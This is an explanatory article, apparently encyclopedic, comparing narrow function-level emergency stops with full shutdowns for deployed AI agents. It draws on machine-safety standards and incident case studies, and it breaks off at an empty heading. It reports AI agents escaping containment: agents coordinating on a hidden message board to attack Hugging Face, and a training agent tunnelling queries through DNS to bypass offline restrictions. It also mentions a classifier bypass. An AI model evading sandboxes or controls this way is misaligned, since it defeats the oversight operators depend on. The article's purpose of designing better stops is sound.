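# Emergency stops for deployed AI systems: switching off one function or shutting down the whole

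## What an emergency stop is, and what it has to stop

An emergency stop is a prepared way to halt a running system, or part of it, to prevent or limit harm. On factory machines it is usually a red button on a yellow background. In software, and in most public debate about artificial intelligence, people call it a kill switch. An AI system in use can pay out money that isn't owed, delete the wrong files, or carry on with a task long after the reason for it has gone. When that happens, how much of the system should be switched off, and who should do it?

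An emergency stop can disable only the faulty function and leave the rest running, or it can shut down the whole system so that the cause can be investigated afterwards. The choice has recently become a political issue. The Indian Express (2026) reported that the governor of California told a panel of experts in September 2026 to study the idea of a kill switch, after a string of hacking incidents involving AI agents and with a federal Kill Switch Act stalled. Emergency stops come from machine safety, where engineers settled most of the terms long before anyone applied them to language models.

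### The stop on a machine

*Safety of machinery* (2015), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the reference text on emergency stops. Engineers know it as ISO 13850. Under its definition, an emergency stop averts or reduces a hazard to people, the machine or the work in progress, and a single human action triggers it. This wording has barely changed since ISO (1996).

ISO also requires the stop to be available at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode, but the stop may not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Until a person resets the stop by hand, no start command has any effect on the operations it halted. The reset allows the machine to be started again but does not itself start it. ISO treats the button as a back-up, so a manufacturer may not fit one in place of guards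 and other safety measures.

A later clause, which is important for AI, requires designers to build the stop so that a decision to use it "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". The worker who sees a sleeve going into the rollers can hit the button without wondering whether the stop will drop a load on someone else, because the designer has already dealt with that risk. The European Commission's guide to the EU's Machinery Directive gives examples of how. An emergency stop may have to leave some components powered after the machine has come to rest, to keep parts from falling, and may have to leave cooling systems and dust extractors running.

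ISO uses the term "span of control" for how much of a machine one emergency stop button covers. The default is the whole machine. ISO permits a narrower span as an exception, for instance where stopping all linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. The Commission adds that if a plant divides its machinery into zones, whatever keeps running in one zone must not endanger anyone in a zone that has stopped. Much of the disagreement about emergency stops for AI is over whether the whole-machine default suits software and whether anyone can meet the Commission's condition.

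Engineers also sort stops by what happens to the power. The categories belong to IEC 60204-1, or IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, a manufacturer's help page, gives each in a line:

- Category 0 cuts power to the actuators (the motors and cylinders that move the machine) at once.
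- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a category 0 stop brakes every joint of a robot arm as fast as possible and may take the arm off its programmed path, while a category 1 stop keeps it on the path until it stands still. The faster stop therefore gives less control over where the arm ends up. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for shutdown in danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. One reason, given in the Commission's guide, is that a fault in the control system could set the machine moving again while the power is still on, so something has to monitor the standstill.

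### A shop and its agent

Suppose an online shoe shop uses an AI agent for customer service. An agent is an AI model joined to a program that lets it use tools over many steps with little supervision. The shop's agent answers questions about sizes and delivery, looks up orders, and issues refunds.

Suppose a customer writes that a pair of shoes has arrived with a split sole. The model processes the message and produces text requesting a refund of a specific amount for that order. As the legal scholar Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it, because the program has access to the account. That program is ordinary software, so someone can halt it by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

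The difficulty is that the parts have different owners.

| Part | What it does for the shop | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns the customer's message into a reply or a request to use a tool | The provider, meaning the company that supplies the model |
| Program | Passes messages to the model, checks its requests and carries them out | The shop, or a software firm that runs it on the shop's behalf |
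| Tool connections | Link the program to the order database and the payment service | The shop at one end, the payment company at the other |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys or tokens that let the program use each account | Whoever issues them: the shop for its database, the payment company for refunds, the provider for the model |
| Servers | Run the program | A cloud company that rents them to the shop |

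The shop is the operator, the organisation that runs the AI system. EU law calls this organisation the deployer. Real arrangements are often more complicated than the table shows, since several programs may share the work it gives to one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The paper describes responsibility for those risks as spread over developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and concludes that none of them can ensure an agent's safety alone.

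### The three categories, applied to software

Suppose the shop's agent starts giving refunds to people who aren't entitled to them. A category 0 stop immediately revokes its credentials and kills the program. This is quick, but like the robot arm, the agent may stop partway through an action. Perhaps the money has left the shop's account but the order isn't yet marked as refunded, so a member of staff refunds the customer again the next morning.

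A category 1 stop takes a little longer. The program stops accepting new conversations, finishes or reverses the refund in progress and passes the open chats to staff before it loses its credentials. It can still do damage during those seconds or minutes, so this kind of stop makes sense only if the shop trusts the program to shut down properly.

The software counterpart of a category 2 stop is a pause, in which the agent waits while the conversation stays in memory and the credentials stay valid. TechTarget, a trade publication, calls this a session quarantine or soft pause, and says it can suspend a troublesome conversation or queue of transactions without crashing the agent. The machine builders' caution seems right for software too, because a single software fault could cause a paused agent with valid credentials for the payment account to resume making payments.

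The comparison with a machine is weakest when it comes to power. A machine's motors stop driving when its energy supply is cut, but the agent has no equivalent supply. Its ability to act depends on a running program, access to a model and valid credentials, and the shop may be able to withdraw only some of these. Unplugging hardware may achieve little because, as The Indian Express points out, AI systems run across many data centres with their own back-up systems. Stopping the agent also doesn't cancel requests it has already sent. A refund that has reached the payment company's queue will go through even if the agent has been shut down.

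Visibility is another weak point. The worker at the rollers can see both the hazard and what the button covers, but nobody can see the limits of a software agent that way. The shop's manager may not know that a second copy of the program handles the overnight messages. This makes the ISO clause about not weighing a stop's effects hard to follow, because it depends on the designer having foreseen those effects, which is difficult when an agent's tools change every few months.

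In Perez's example, a train resists stopping only through its momentum, while a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. Perez also notes that in realistic settings agents more commonly fail by drifting from their task in small, sensible-looking steps, and for a shoe shop that is surely the more likely problem. In either case, TechTarget's advice is to keep the switch outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot ignore or disable it. A chat message telling the agent to stop is therefore not an emergency stop, because it works only if the model follows it.

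### How much is "the whole system"?

A function-level stop disables one capability, tool, use or user group and leaves the rest of the system running. The shop might revoke the agent's credential for refunds, so that it can still answer questions and find orders but cannot pay anyone. If the false claims come from accounts less than a week old, the shop might instead bar the agent from dealing with those accounts. A full shutdown stops the whole system, as far as the party ordering it has control. In the shop's case, the chat window closes and the program stops.

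TechTarget discusses nearly the same fault, a support agent that issues refunds outside policy, and suggests the fairly heavy response of disabling the agent, revoking its access to tools and halting current sessions. The same article advises against a global hard stop for lesser problems, such as slight data drift or an unplanned bill. Its only rule for telling the two kinds of problem apart is the needs of the business, so readers still have to decide which response a problem calls for.

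The Commission's condition about zones applies to a function-level stop. Suppose the shop withdraws the refund tool but nobody changes the agent's instructions, so the agent keeps telling customers that their money is on its way. The part still running is then creating problems for the part that has stopped. A function-level stop therefore has to cover what the agent promises as well as what it can do.

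Whether a stop counts as narrow or full also depends on which system you are considering. The *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, turns off the AI component of a product and leaves the product in use, as when a safety driver takes over from an automated driving system. In the same way, a full shutdown of the shop's agent is a function-level stop for its website, where people can still buy shoes.

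A stop that is complete for one company may be only partial for another. The shop can shut down its own agent completely, but the provider's model will go on serving other customers, whose use the shop has neither the means nor the right to stop. The provider can cut off only the shop, which is a narrow stop for the provider but leaves the shop's agent without a model. It can also withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026 after an order from the US government. The payment company can freeze the refund credential, which ends everything the agent does with that company but removes only one of the agent's three functions for the shop. Perez concludes that, for agents in general, the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop a part, but none of them can stop the whole. An order to "shut down the AI" is therefore unclear unless it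 specifies who must shut down what.

The goal of an emergency stop is a safe state, a condition in which the halted system, and whatever depends on it, does no further harm. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez complains that the Act does not settle what counts as a safe state. For the shop, it means that no refund is half paid, nobody can use the agent's credentials, and the customers who were waiting know that a person will answer them. If the program has stopped but forty people are looking at a frozen chat window, the shop has not yet reached a safe state.

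Those forty people need a fallback, which is whatever does the work once the AI function is off. It could be a queue for human staff, a fixed rule (refund anything under £20 if there is a photograph), or last month's version of the agent. CSIRO uses the word differently, for a mechanism that returns the system to its state before the AI's decision. That is useful too, but it only undoes a past decision, and the next customer still needs an answer. CSIRO also warns that performance then depends heavily on the quality of the non-AI components. If a shop has two support staff and no written refund rules, its manager will be very slow to press the stop button.

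### Five steps, from noticing to restarting

An emergency stop can fail even when its button works. Early on 27 February 2026, at Davis station near Boston, a man fell at the foot of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. In Perez's account, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes with a marked stop button beside them, until a transit employee used it. He died ten days later. The hazard was visible and the button was there, but none of the riders decided to press it. It therefore helps to treat a stop as five steps, any of which can fail while the others work: detect, decide, act, confirm and recover.

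The shop might detect a problem from a count of refunds per hour, an odd complaint, or a bookkeeper who notices on Friday. Whoever designs the stop has to choose its trigger, the evidence or measured condition that justifies a stop or starts one automatically. A manager who sees a jump in refunds knows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is the refund tool, the model or a batch of forged photographs. The manager needs to know the cause to switch off only the faulty function.

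Deciding means settling whether to stop and how much to stop. It depends on stop authority, the right to order a stop, as distinct from the technical ability to carry it out. A support worker on the night shift may see the bad refunds but have no right to halt anything, and an engineer who holds every credential may have no right to close the shop's main service channel. ISO's clause keeps this step very short on a factory floor. Deciding whether to stop an agent takes longer because someone usually has to consider the effects, and the refunds continue in the meantime.

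Acting means applying the halt. Designers have to choose which of the three categories to use and at which stop site to apply it. A stop site is a place in the deployment where a halt can take effect, such as the model, a tool connection or a server. Switching off the server and revoking the refund credential both stop the refunds, but customers can still ask about delivery if only the credential is revoked.

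Confirmation is easy with a machine, because people can see that it has stopped. The shop has to check. Someone tries the revoked credential to make sure it fails, watches the payment account for another refund, and searches for the second copy of the program. A dashboard light that turns red when somebody presses the button isn't enough, because it shows only that the button was pressed. Designers need to decide what observation would prove the halt, and ask whether anyone has ever rehearsed it.

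Recovery means repairing the damage, correcting the fault, and restarting the system. The shop has to reclaim the false refunds, pay the genuine ones that the stop interrupted, and decide who may turn the agent back on and after what checks. ISO's rule that a reset must not itself start the machine is a good model because it separates ending the emergency from deciding that the machine is ready to run. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully explains when operation may resume.

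Whether a stop is narrow or full changes which of these steps are most demanding. To switch off refunds alone, the shop has to reliably detect the fault and then confirm that it has not moved to another function. To shut down the whole agent, the shop can know much less about the cause, but it needs a fallback that can handle the full load from the first minute, possibly for days.

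## The case for switching off only the faulty function

Supporters of the function-level stop recommend that the operator first switch off the smallest part that could be causing the harm, then check whether the harm has ended, and shut down more if it hasn't. A full shutdown remains available throughout. Much of the case for this order is based on how people behave when stopping a system is disruptive.

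Suppose the shoe shop's bookkeeper spots an odd jump in refunds on a Friday afternoon. If the fault is real and nobody acts, the shop will lose about £8,000 by Monday. Shutting down the whole agent for the weekend would cost £4,000 in lost sales and overtime. Turning off refunds would cost £400, because staff can deal with the backlog on Monday. A manager who counts only money should act when the probability of a real fault, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of stopping. The manager should therefore shut down the agent only if the probability of a fault is above 50%, but should turn off refunds if it is above 5%. Even if there is a one-in-five chance that turning off refunds won't stop the fault, that threshold rises only to about 6%, and the jump in refunds probably makes a fault at least that likely.

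The calculation depends on the shop being able to recover if the first switch doesn't stop the fault. It can reclaim a false refund or write it off. If the agent were deleting customer records, taking an hour to discover that the first switch hadn't stopped it would do far more damage.

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) made a similar argument about the companies that supply the most capable AI models. A full shutdown is more likely than a targeted restriction to break customers' applications and send them to a competitor, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. O'Brien, Ee and Williams worry that companies will hesitate much longer to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses have built on. They propose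 smaller restrictions partly so that companies will be willing to act as a precaution.

This argument rests on reasoning about incentives, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. Some evidence suggests that harmful systems usually go unstopped. Perez had two language models code reports of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained. For agentic systems, the missing element was mostly the technical means to stop them. That supports building more ways to stop an agent, but it doesn't show whether people would have used one that switches off a single function.

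Stops that cause little disruption may also give staff less reason to bypass them. The security company Check Point warns that users bypass controls that interrupt too readily, according to the Finnish trade site ETN. ETN gives no figures for this, but it is plausible. Check Point would still stop a hijacked agent immediately and automatically. It considers overeager agents, such as one that deletes files to get past an obstacle, the more common problem. For these, it prefers to block the single action and offer the agent a safe alternative. In the company's own experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without any controls. Check Point sells security products and ran the trial in a research setting, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

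### A graded set of responses

*Deployment corrections* was an early attempt to set out the steps between doing nothing and shutting down. The right-hand column below applies each kind of step to the shop.

| Kind of restriction | Examples from O'Brien and colleagues | For the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block particular people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list | Bar accounts less than a week old |
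| Frequency | Cap the prompts, tool calls or number of users | Allow ten refunds an hour |
| Capabilities or features | Filter outputs, limit autonomy, reduce how much text the model can process at once | Block any refund above £50 |
| Uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications, limit access to tools | Answer questions but issue no refunds |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, power it off, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Close the agent |

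A company can combine these restrictions. For example, it might limit a model's autonomy only in high-stakes applications, or let outside auditors use a feature that it has withdrawn from everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic restrictions where a failure would happen faster than people could react, and manual ones for problems that preset thresholds miss or that need careful thought.

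One of their invented cases shows how a narrow stop can work before anyone has found the culprits. A company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, which makes it practical to build agents that run continuously. Journalists then discover that political groups are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government, and that other agents are stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and spends several months identifying the people responsible before lifting it again. The restriction works without their names because all the agents depend on the higher limit. The shop could similarly cap refunds at ten an hour while it investigates. If the average refund is £60, it would lose at most £600 an hour.

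All of this depends on the provider controlling access to the model. The paper excludes models whose files anyone can download, because nobody can enforce most of these restrictions on a copy running on someone else's computer.

The same institute repeated the list almost unchanged a year later in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which describes the measures as a spectrum and adds that they need thresholds, logging and continuous monitoring to support them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares companies' own policies, including those of Meta, Amazon and xAI. It lists access restrictions and conditions for halting deployment as separate elements. The halting commitments apply when a model develops dangerous capabilities before the protections are ready, so they mainly concern decisions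 about release. They give little guidance on how to handle a single faulty function in a product that people already use.

Corporate standards come closer to that problem. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022) requires product teams to make sure that the people overseeing a system understand when and how to override or interrupt it. Teams must test this on a near-release version under realistic conditions. If a system proves unfit for one of its intended uses, the team must remove that use from customer materials and warn existing customers, fix the shortfall, or discontinue the system. Removing a use from customer materials doesn't disable it, so someone still has to build a way to switch it off.

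ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and NIST, the US standards institute, publishes an AI risk framework. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, JetStream claims that, under both, organisations should be able to disengage or shut down AI that operates outside approved boundaries. JetStream sells a kill switch, so it has a commercial interest in this reading, and its statement doesn't specify whether disabling one feature would be enough.

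### Feature flags

A feature flag is a setting that software reads while it runs, so that someone can turn a function on or off without releasing a new version. In the shop's program, a flag could control whether the program carries out the model's refund requests. When the manager switches the flag off, the program rejects new refund requests, but the model keeps answering questions about sizes and deliveries. The program has to check the flag immediately before each payment, because if it checks only when a conversation opens, customers who are already chatting can still get refunds.

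Every running copy of the program has to receive the changed setting. A copy that checks the settings server once a minute may keep paying refunds for up to a minute. TechTarget recommends pushing the change to the agents instead, with the stop taking effect within fractions of a second. A copy that has lost its network connection won't receive the change either way, so TechTarget suggests that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode when it loses contact with its controls. Another common weakness is that the flag doesn't cover every route, so an agent that can no longer pay refunds may still be able to issue £60 gift vouchers.

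Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 provides real timings for a stop of this kind, although the service was conventional and no AI model was at fault. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reprints Google's incident report in full. The fault was in Service Control, which checks that each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May engineers added a new quota check, along with a "red-button" to turn off that check alone. They did not put the new code behind a feature flag, and it could not handle errors properly. The faulty code first ran two weeks later, when a policy change with blank fields triggered it and Service Control began crashing worldwide.

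| Minutes from the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The policy change enters the database and spreads worldwide within seconds |
| 2 | Engineers are investigating |
| 10 | They have found the cause and are putting the red button in place |
| 25 | The red button is ready to roll out |
| 40 | The rollout is complete and regions are recovering, the smaller ones first |

Diagnosis took at most ten of those forty minutes. Engineers spent the rest preparing and distributing a stop that already existed in the code, although the fault had spread in seconds. Anyone who plans to rely on a narrow switch should therefore measure how long it takes to reach every copy of the program.

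Some customers had to wait much longer. In us-central-1, a large region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they relied on, and full recovery took up to about two hours and forty minutes. An hour after the outage began, and some twenty minutes after the red button had reached every region, Ventrata was still warning its customers that checkout and payments might fail. Google's public status page had also gone down, which delayed the company's first notice by about an hour.

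Google promised afterwards to put all changes to critical programs behind feature flags that are off by default. Google believes a flag would have exposed this fault in testing, because engineers could have turned the feature on gradually, starting with internal projects. It also promised to make Service Control "fail open", meaning that requests still go through if a check breaks. The shop's program should do the opposite with refunds and treat them as switched off if it cannot read the refund flag.

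### Withdrawing one tool's credential

The shop can also revoke the credential that lets the program issue refunds. The payment company then rejects refund requests from every copy of the program that uses the credential, including the forgotten one that handles overnight messages. Customers can still chat and look up orders. Unlike a flag, revocation doesn't depend on the program checking a setting, so it is the better choice if someone may have tampered with the program.

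Revoking the credential can go wrong when the manager doesn't know exactly what uses it. If the support staff's own refund screen shares the credential, revoking it also disables the screen they would fall back on. If the overnight copy has a separate credential, the false refunds will start again at midnight.

Products also differ greatly in how soon a withdrawal takes effect. On the Snowflake data platform, when an administrator tightens an agent's permissions, the change applies to the agent's next request, even in sessions already open, according to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents*. *Agent Lifecycle*, from the smaller supplier GDP Labs, describes a "permanent kill switch" that prevents an agent from delegating further access but leaves tokens already issued valid until they expire. If the shop's refund tokens lasted an hour, the agent could keep issuing refunds for up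 to an hour after the manager had revoked its access.

Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, has a kill switch that alarms cannot trigger automatically. To stop an AI agent from obtaining new tokens, an administrator must manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorisation server. Someone in a hurry could easily miss one, so organisations using the switch should list in advance the items to disable.

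### Filtering one kind of request

A filter can be narrower than either of these. The shop could block refunds above £50, or refunds on orders where no returned parcel has arrived, and let the agent pay the rest. The filter can screen customers' messages before they reach the model, or check each refund request from the model before the program carries it out. Checking the requests is safer for refunds, because a rule about an amount is easier to enforce than a guess about what a customer's message means. The shop can roll out a fixed rule as quickly as a feature flag, but a filter that learns from examples takes longer, because someone must collect the examples and test the filter.

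Filters fail by letting bad requests through and by blocking good ones. A customer refused an £80 refund may get round the filter by claiming £40 twice. In a much larger case, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 behind classifiers, programs that sort requests by content. The classifiers sent anything touching cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model and everything else to the full one. As Perez recounts, the US government then pointed to a demonstrated way round the safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass narrow and already known, but trained another classifier to block it before restoring access.

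Google's pause of Gemini's image generation suggests how to decide what to switch off. In February 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics were attacking the AI app for images that misrepresented the race of historical figures. The next day, a Google senior vice-president traced the problem to two errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts.

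Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people, including many that would have been fine. A filter for only the bad images would have had to recognise historical and cultural errors reliably, which Google had just failed to do. Telling whether someone has asked for a picture of a person is much easier. The stop still left most of Gemini running and didn't affect Google Search or the company's other products. It also caused fairly little disruption, because the feature was only three weeks old.

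Likewise, if nobody can reliably tell forged photographs from real ones, the shop should turn off all refunds that rely on a photograph and leave the forgery detector for later.

### Returning to an earlier version

If the false refunds began after Tuesday's update, the shop can restore Monday's version. This undoes the update's changes and keeps every function running, including refunds. The switch can take minutes if the old version is still on the servers, but longer if engineers have to rebuild it. Some open conversations may still finish on the faulty version.

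A "version" has to include everything that affects the agent's behaviour. An engineer who restores Monday's program but keeps Tuesday's instructions to the model may not have undone the fault. The provider may also have retired the old model.

Going back to an older version helps only if that version is sound. If the only change is that customers have learned to forge photographs, the forgeries will fool Monday's agent just as well. In the Google Cloud outage, the faulty code had been in place for two weeks before it caused any trouble, so returning to the previous week's program would probably have kept the fault. When it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company also withdraw one or more older models.

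They also combine the method with restrictions on users. If someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the company could limit the current model to approved safety-critical customers. Everyone else could still use the weaker previous generation until the company fixed the problem.

### Restricting some users or regions

When the harm comes from a recognisable group, such as new accounts, the shop can send that group's requests to human staff and keep all of the agent's functions on for everyone else. If the program checks the account's age on every request, the restriction takes effect on each copy as soon as that copy has the new rule. Companies have restricted access for whole countries in this way, and O'Brien and colleagues cite OpenAI's blocking of users in Italy.

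Cutting off only some users requires knowing who they are, which can be difficult. Fraudsters can buy older accounts and make their connection appear to come from another country. Identifying users is harder for AI providers than for shops, because a provider may know which business pays for access but not who that business's customers are. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models because of an order that covered only foreign nationals. Everyone lost access because the company could not sort its users by nationality. A company that wants to be able to stop only some users has to collect the information that distinguishes them in advance.

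Honest customers in the blocked group also lose out. Someone who opened an account yesterday to buy one pair of shoes may have a valid claim, so the human queue matters even for a narrow stop.

### Widening the stop

To work outwards, the shop must decide when to move to the next step. It could write a rule in advance to turn off refunds, watch the payment account for ten minutes, and shut down the whole agent if another false refund appears. Without such a rule, the manager may keep trying small fixes while the shop loses money. Each extra switch also needs its own tests, so a shop should limit how many it builds.

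Software companies now sell products that let operators choose how much to stop. One is Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. For the shop, that would mean blocking one refund, ending one customer's chat, stopping the agent, or stopping every agent the business runs. MuleSoft claims that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no test of this.

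MuleSoft's product instructions, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, explain how to stop one agent. The customer routes the agent's traffic through model proxies, which are checkpoints between agents and the models they use. A detection tool flags suspicious behaviour, but the proxies block the agent's identity only after a person reviews the behaviour and chooses quarantine. MuleSoft says that a user can undo a mistaken quarantine in seconds. Administrators have to install the kill switch on every proxy they want to protect, because an agent can still reach a model through any unprotected proxy it has access to. The feature works only on gateways that customers manage themselves.

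This is a fairly blunt tool for the shop, because an agent without a model can't issue refunds or answer questions about sizes. To stop only the refunds this way, the shop would have to run them through a separate agent with its own identity. JetStream similarly says its AI Kill Switch can shut down one agent without affecting the others, though Help Net Security reports the claim without any test results. The claim also covers only whole agents, so the shop would again have to divide its agent before a fault appeared.

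O'Brien and colleagues' second invented case ends with a full shutdown. People use a leaked model to find prompts that get past the safety filters on another company's model, which begins to give out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. That company first automatically removes users flagged by its monitoring. New attacks arrive faster than engineers can block them, so it considers limiting access to approved customers and its own testers. But the attackers are good enough at hacking to break into those customers' accounts and continue the attacks, so the company withdraws the model from everyone.

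## The case for shutting down the whole system

Supporters of a full shutdown would have the operator stop everything first, then turn each part back on once someone has shown that it is sound. This reverses the burden of proof, because a function-level stop leaves each function running until someone has reason to suspect it.

At the shoe shop, the manager would shut down the whole agent on Friday afternoon. Staff would then test it with invented customers and no access to real accounts. If it answers questions about sizes and delivery correctly, that function could return the same evening and order lookups soon after, while refunds would stay off until Monday. This would cost the shop much less than the £4,000 it would lose by keeping the whole agent off all weekend.

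Suppose two hours of testing with the chat closed costs £300 in lost sales, and refunds stay off until Monday either way. Turning off only refunds avoids that loss. But if there is a one-in-five chance that this doesn't stop the fault, the shop risks further damage before anyone notices, and then has to close the agent anyway. The two approaches cost the same on average if the further damage would come to £1,200, and above that, stopping everything first is cheaper. If testing took the whole weekend, the break-even figure would rise to £14,400. A full shutdown therefore makes most sense when damage mounts quickly and staff can test the sound parts quickly.

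### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. A software fault cost it more than $460 million after 45 minutes of trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated and set out what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight agreed to without admitting or denying its findings.

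The fault was in a router, a program that split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to count the shares traded and stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 engineers moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

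In July 2012 Knight prepared new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August the flag started the new code on seven servers, which handled their orders correctly. On the eighth it started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

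Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but they didn't usually read such messages. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Because that account collected trades from several sources, they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from.

The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Orders were still arriving with the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. The team had gone back to an earlier version, as the shop might after a bad update, but here the earlier version contained the fault. The SEC doesn't say when this happened or how much it added to the loss.

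According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The firm already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. The SEC imposed a $12 million penalty on Knight.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Leaving the router off for the morning would very likely have cost much less. Disconnecting only the eighth server would have been even better, but nobody knew it was the faulty one. Stopping the router would also have shut down only one function of the firm, since most of Knight's trading didn't go through it. The case therefore supports shutting down a whole component when its output is plainly wrong, without waiting to find the faulty part. It gives less support to shutting down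 the entire firm.

Knight's router was conventional software, and its fault was a fixed piece of code that engineers could find and delete. An AI agent may misbehave only when a customer words a request in a certain way, and may behave correctly when staff test it. That makes the cause harder to find, which favours a full shutdown. But the shutdown may also last longer, because it is harder to show that a function is sound enough to restore. Knight is also only one incident, which is too little evidence to judge how often partial corrections backfire. In the Google Cloud outage, engineers found the cause within ten minutes and the narrow stop worked.

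### When nobody knows how far the fault extends

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez notes that the first public account described a single system that had strayed in pursuit of its test objective. Five weeks later, investigators reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on their own message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anyone who used the first account to decide what to stop would have stopped far too little.

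This argument would justify too many shutdowns. Operators rarely know the extent of a fault at the start, so if ignorance alone justified a full shutdown, the shop would have to shut down its agent after every odd complaint. The argument needs a minimum for how serious the signal must be and a limit on how long the uncertainty may last.

OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company's monitoring alerts its safety, security and research teams to likely breaches of critical security boundaries. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the teams must pause the affected activity immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. They don't have to find the cause first. The shop could similarly require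 its manager to shut down the agent if nobody can explain a jump in refunds within 15 minutes.

### When functions share the same parts

All three of the shop agent's functions use the same model, and they may also share a memory and a set of credentials. Suppose a fraudster finds wording that gets the model to treat him as another customer. He can use it to claim that customer's refund, and also to look up her order and get her address. If the bookkeeper notices the missing money and the manager turns off only refunds, the losses stop and the problem appears to be over, but the agent keeps giving out addresses.

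The strength of this argument depends on where the fault is. If someone has typed the wrong limit into the refund tool, it doesn't matter that order lookups use the same model. An operator can also reduce the sharing in advance by giving each function its own credential and clearing the agent's memory between conversations. Separating the model is much harder, because two copies of it have the same weaknesses and running two different models costs more.

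Operators may also not know which parts their system's functions share. At Knight Capital, the new code shared a flag with Power Peg, a function that had been out of use for nine years and that nobody was thinking about. An operator who can't confidently list the parts an agent's functions share has a stronger reason to shut down the whole system.

### When the agent can take another route

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run had to identify the writer of a blog post from clues. It was meant to work offline, from a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes what the agent did when its search tool returned unrelated results.

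The agent wrote code to query other search engines, but the requests failed. It guessed that the question came from a published test, downloaded the test's data from the stored web and searched the data for the answer. It then tried to contact a public chatbot and was blocked. It found that it could still reach the internet through the Domain Name System (DNS), the service that turns website names into numerical addresses. It used a public service that passes questions on through DNS to ask the chatbot for the capital of France, and received the right answer. It sent 18 more questions the same way. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and the other four asked about ways to search or reach the wider web.

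The search tool was still on but had failed to help. Switching it off would have left the agent with much the same problem, and the agent might well have tried the same alternatives. If OpenAI had closed each route only after the agent tried it, it would not have prevented the next attempt.

The agent had so many alternatives because it could write and run code. The shop's agent can only answer questions, look up orders and issue refunds. An engineer can list every way it could give away money, including gift vouchers and discount codes, and block them all. The argument for a full shutdown is therefore much stronger for agents that can run code or use a network freely than for agents with a short, fixed list of tools. A middle option is to withdraw all the tools together and leave the model able only to produce text.

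### When people have to act under pressure

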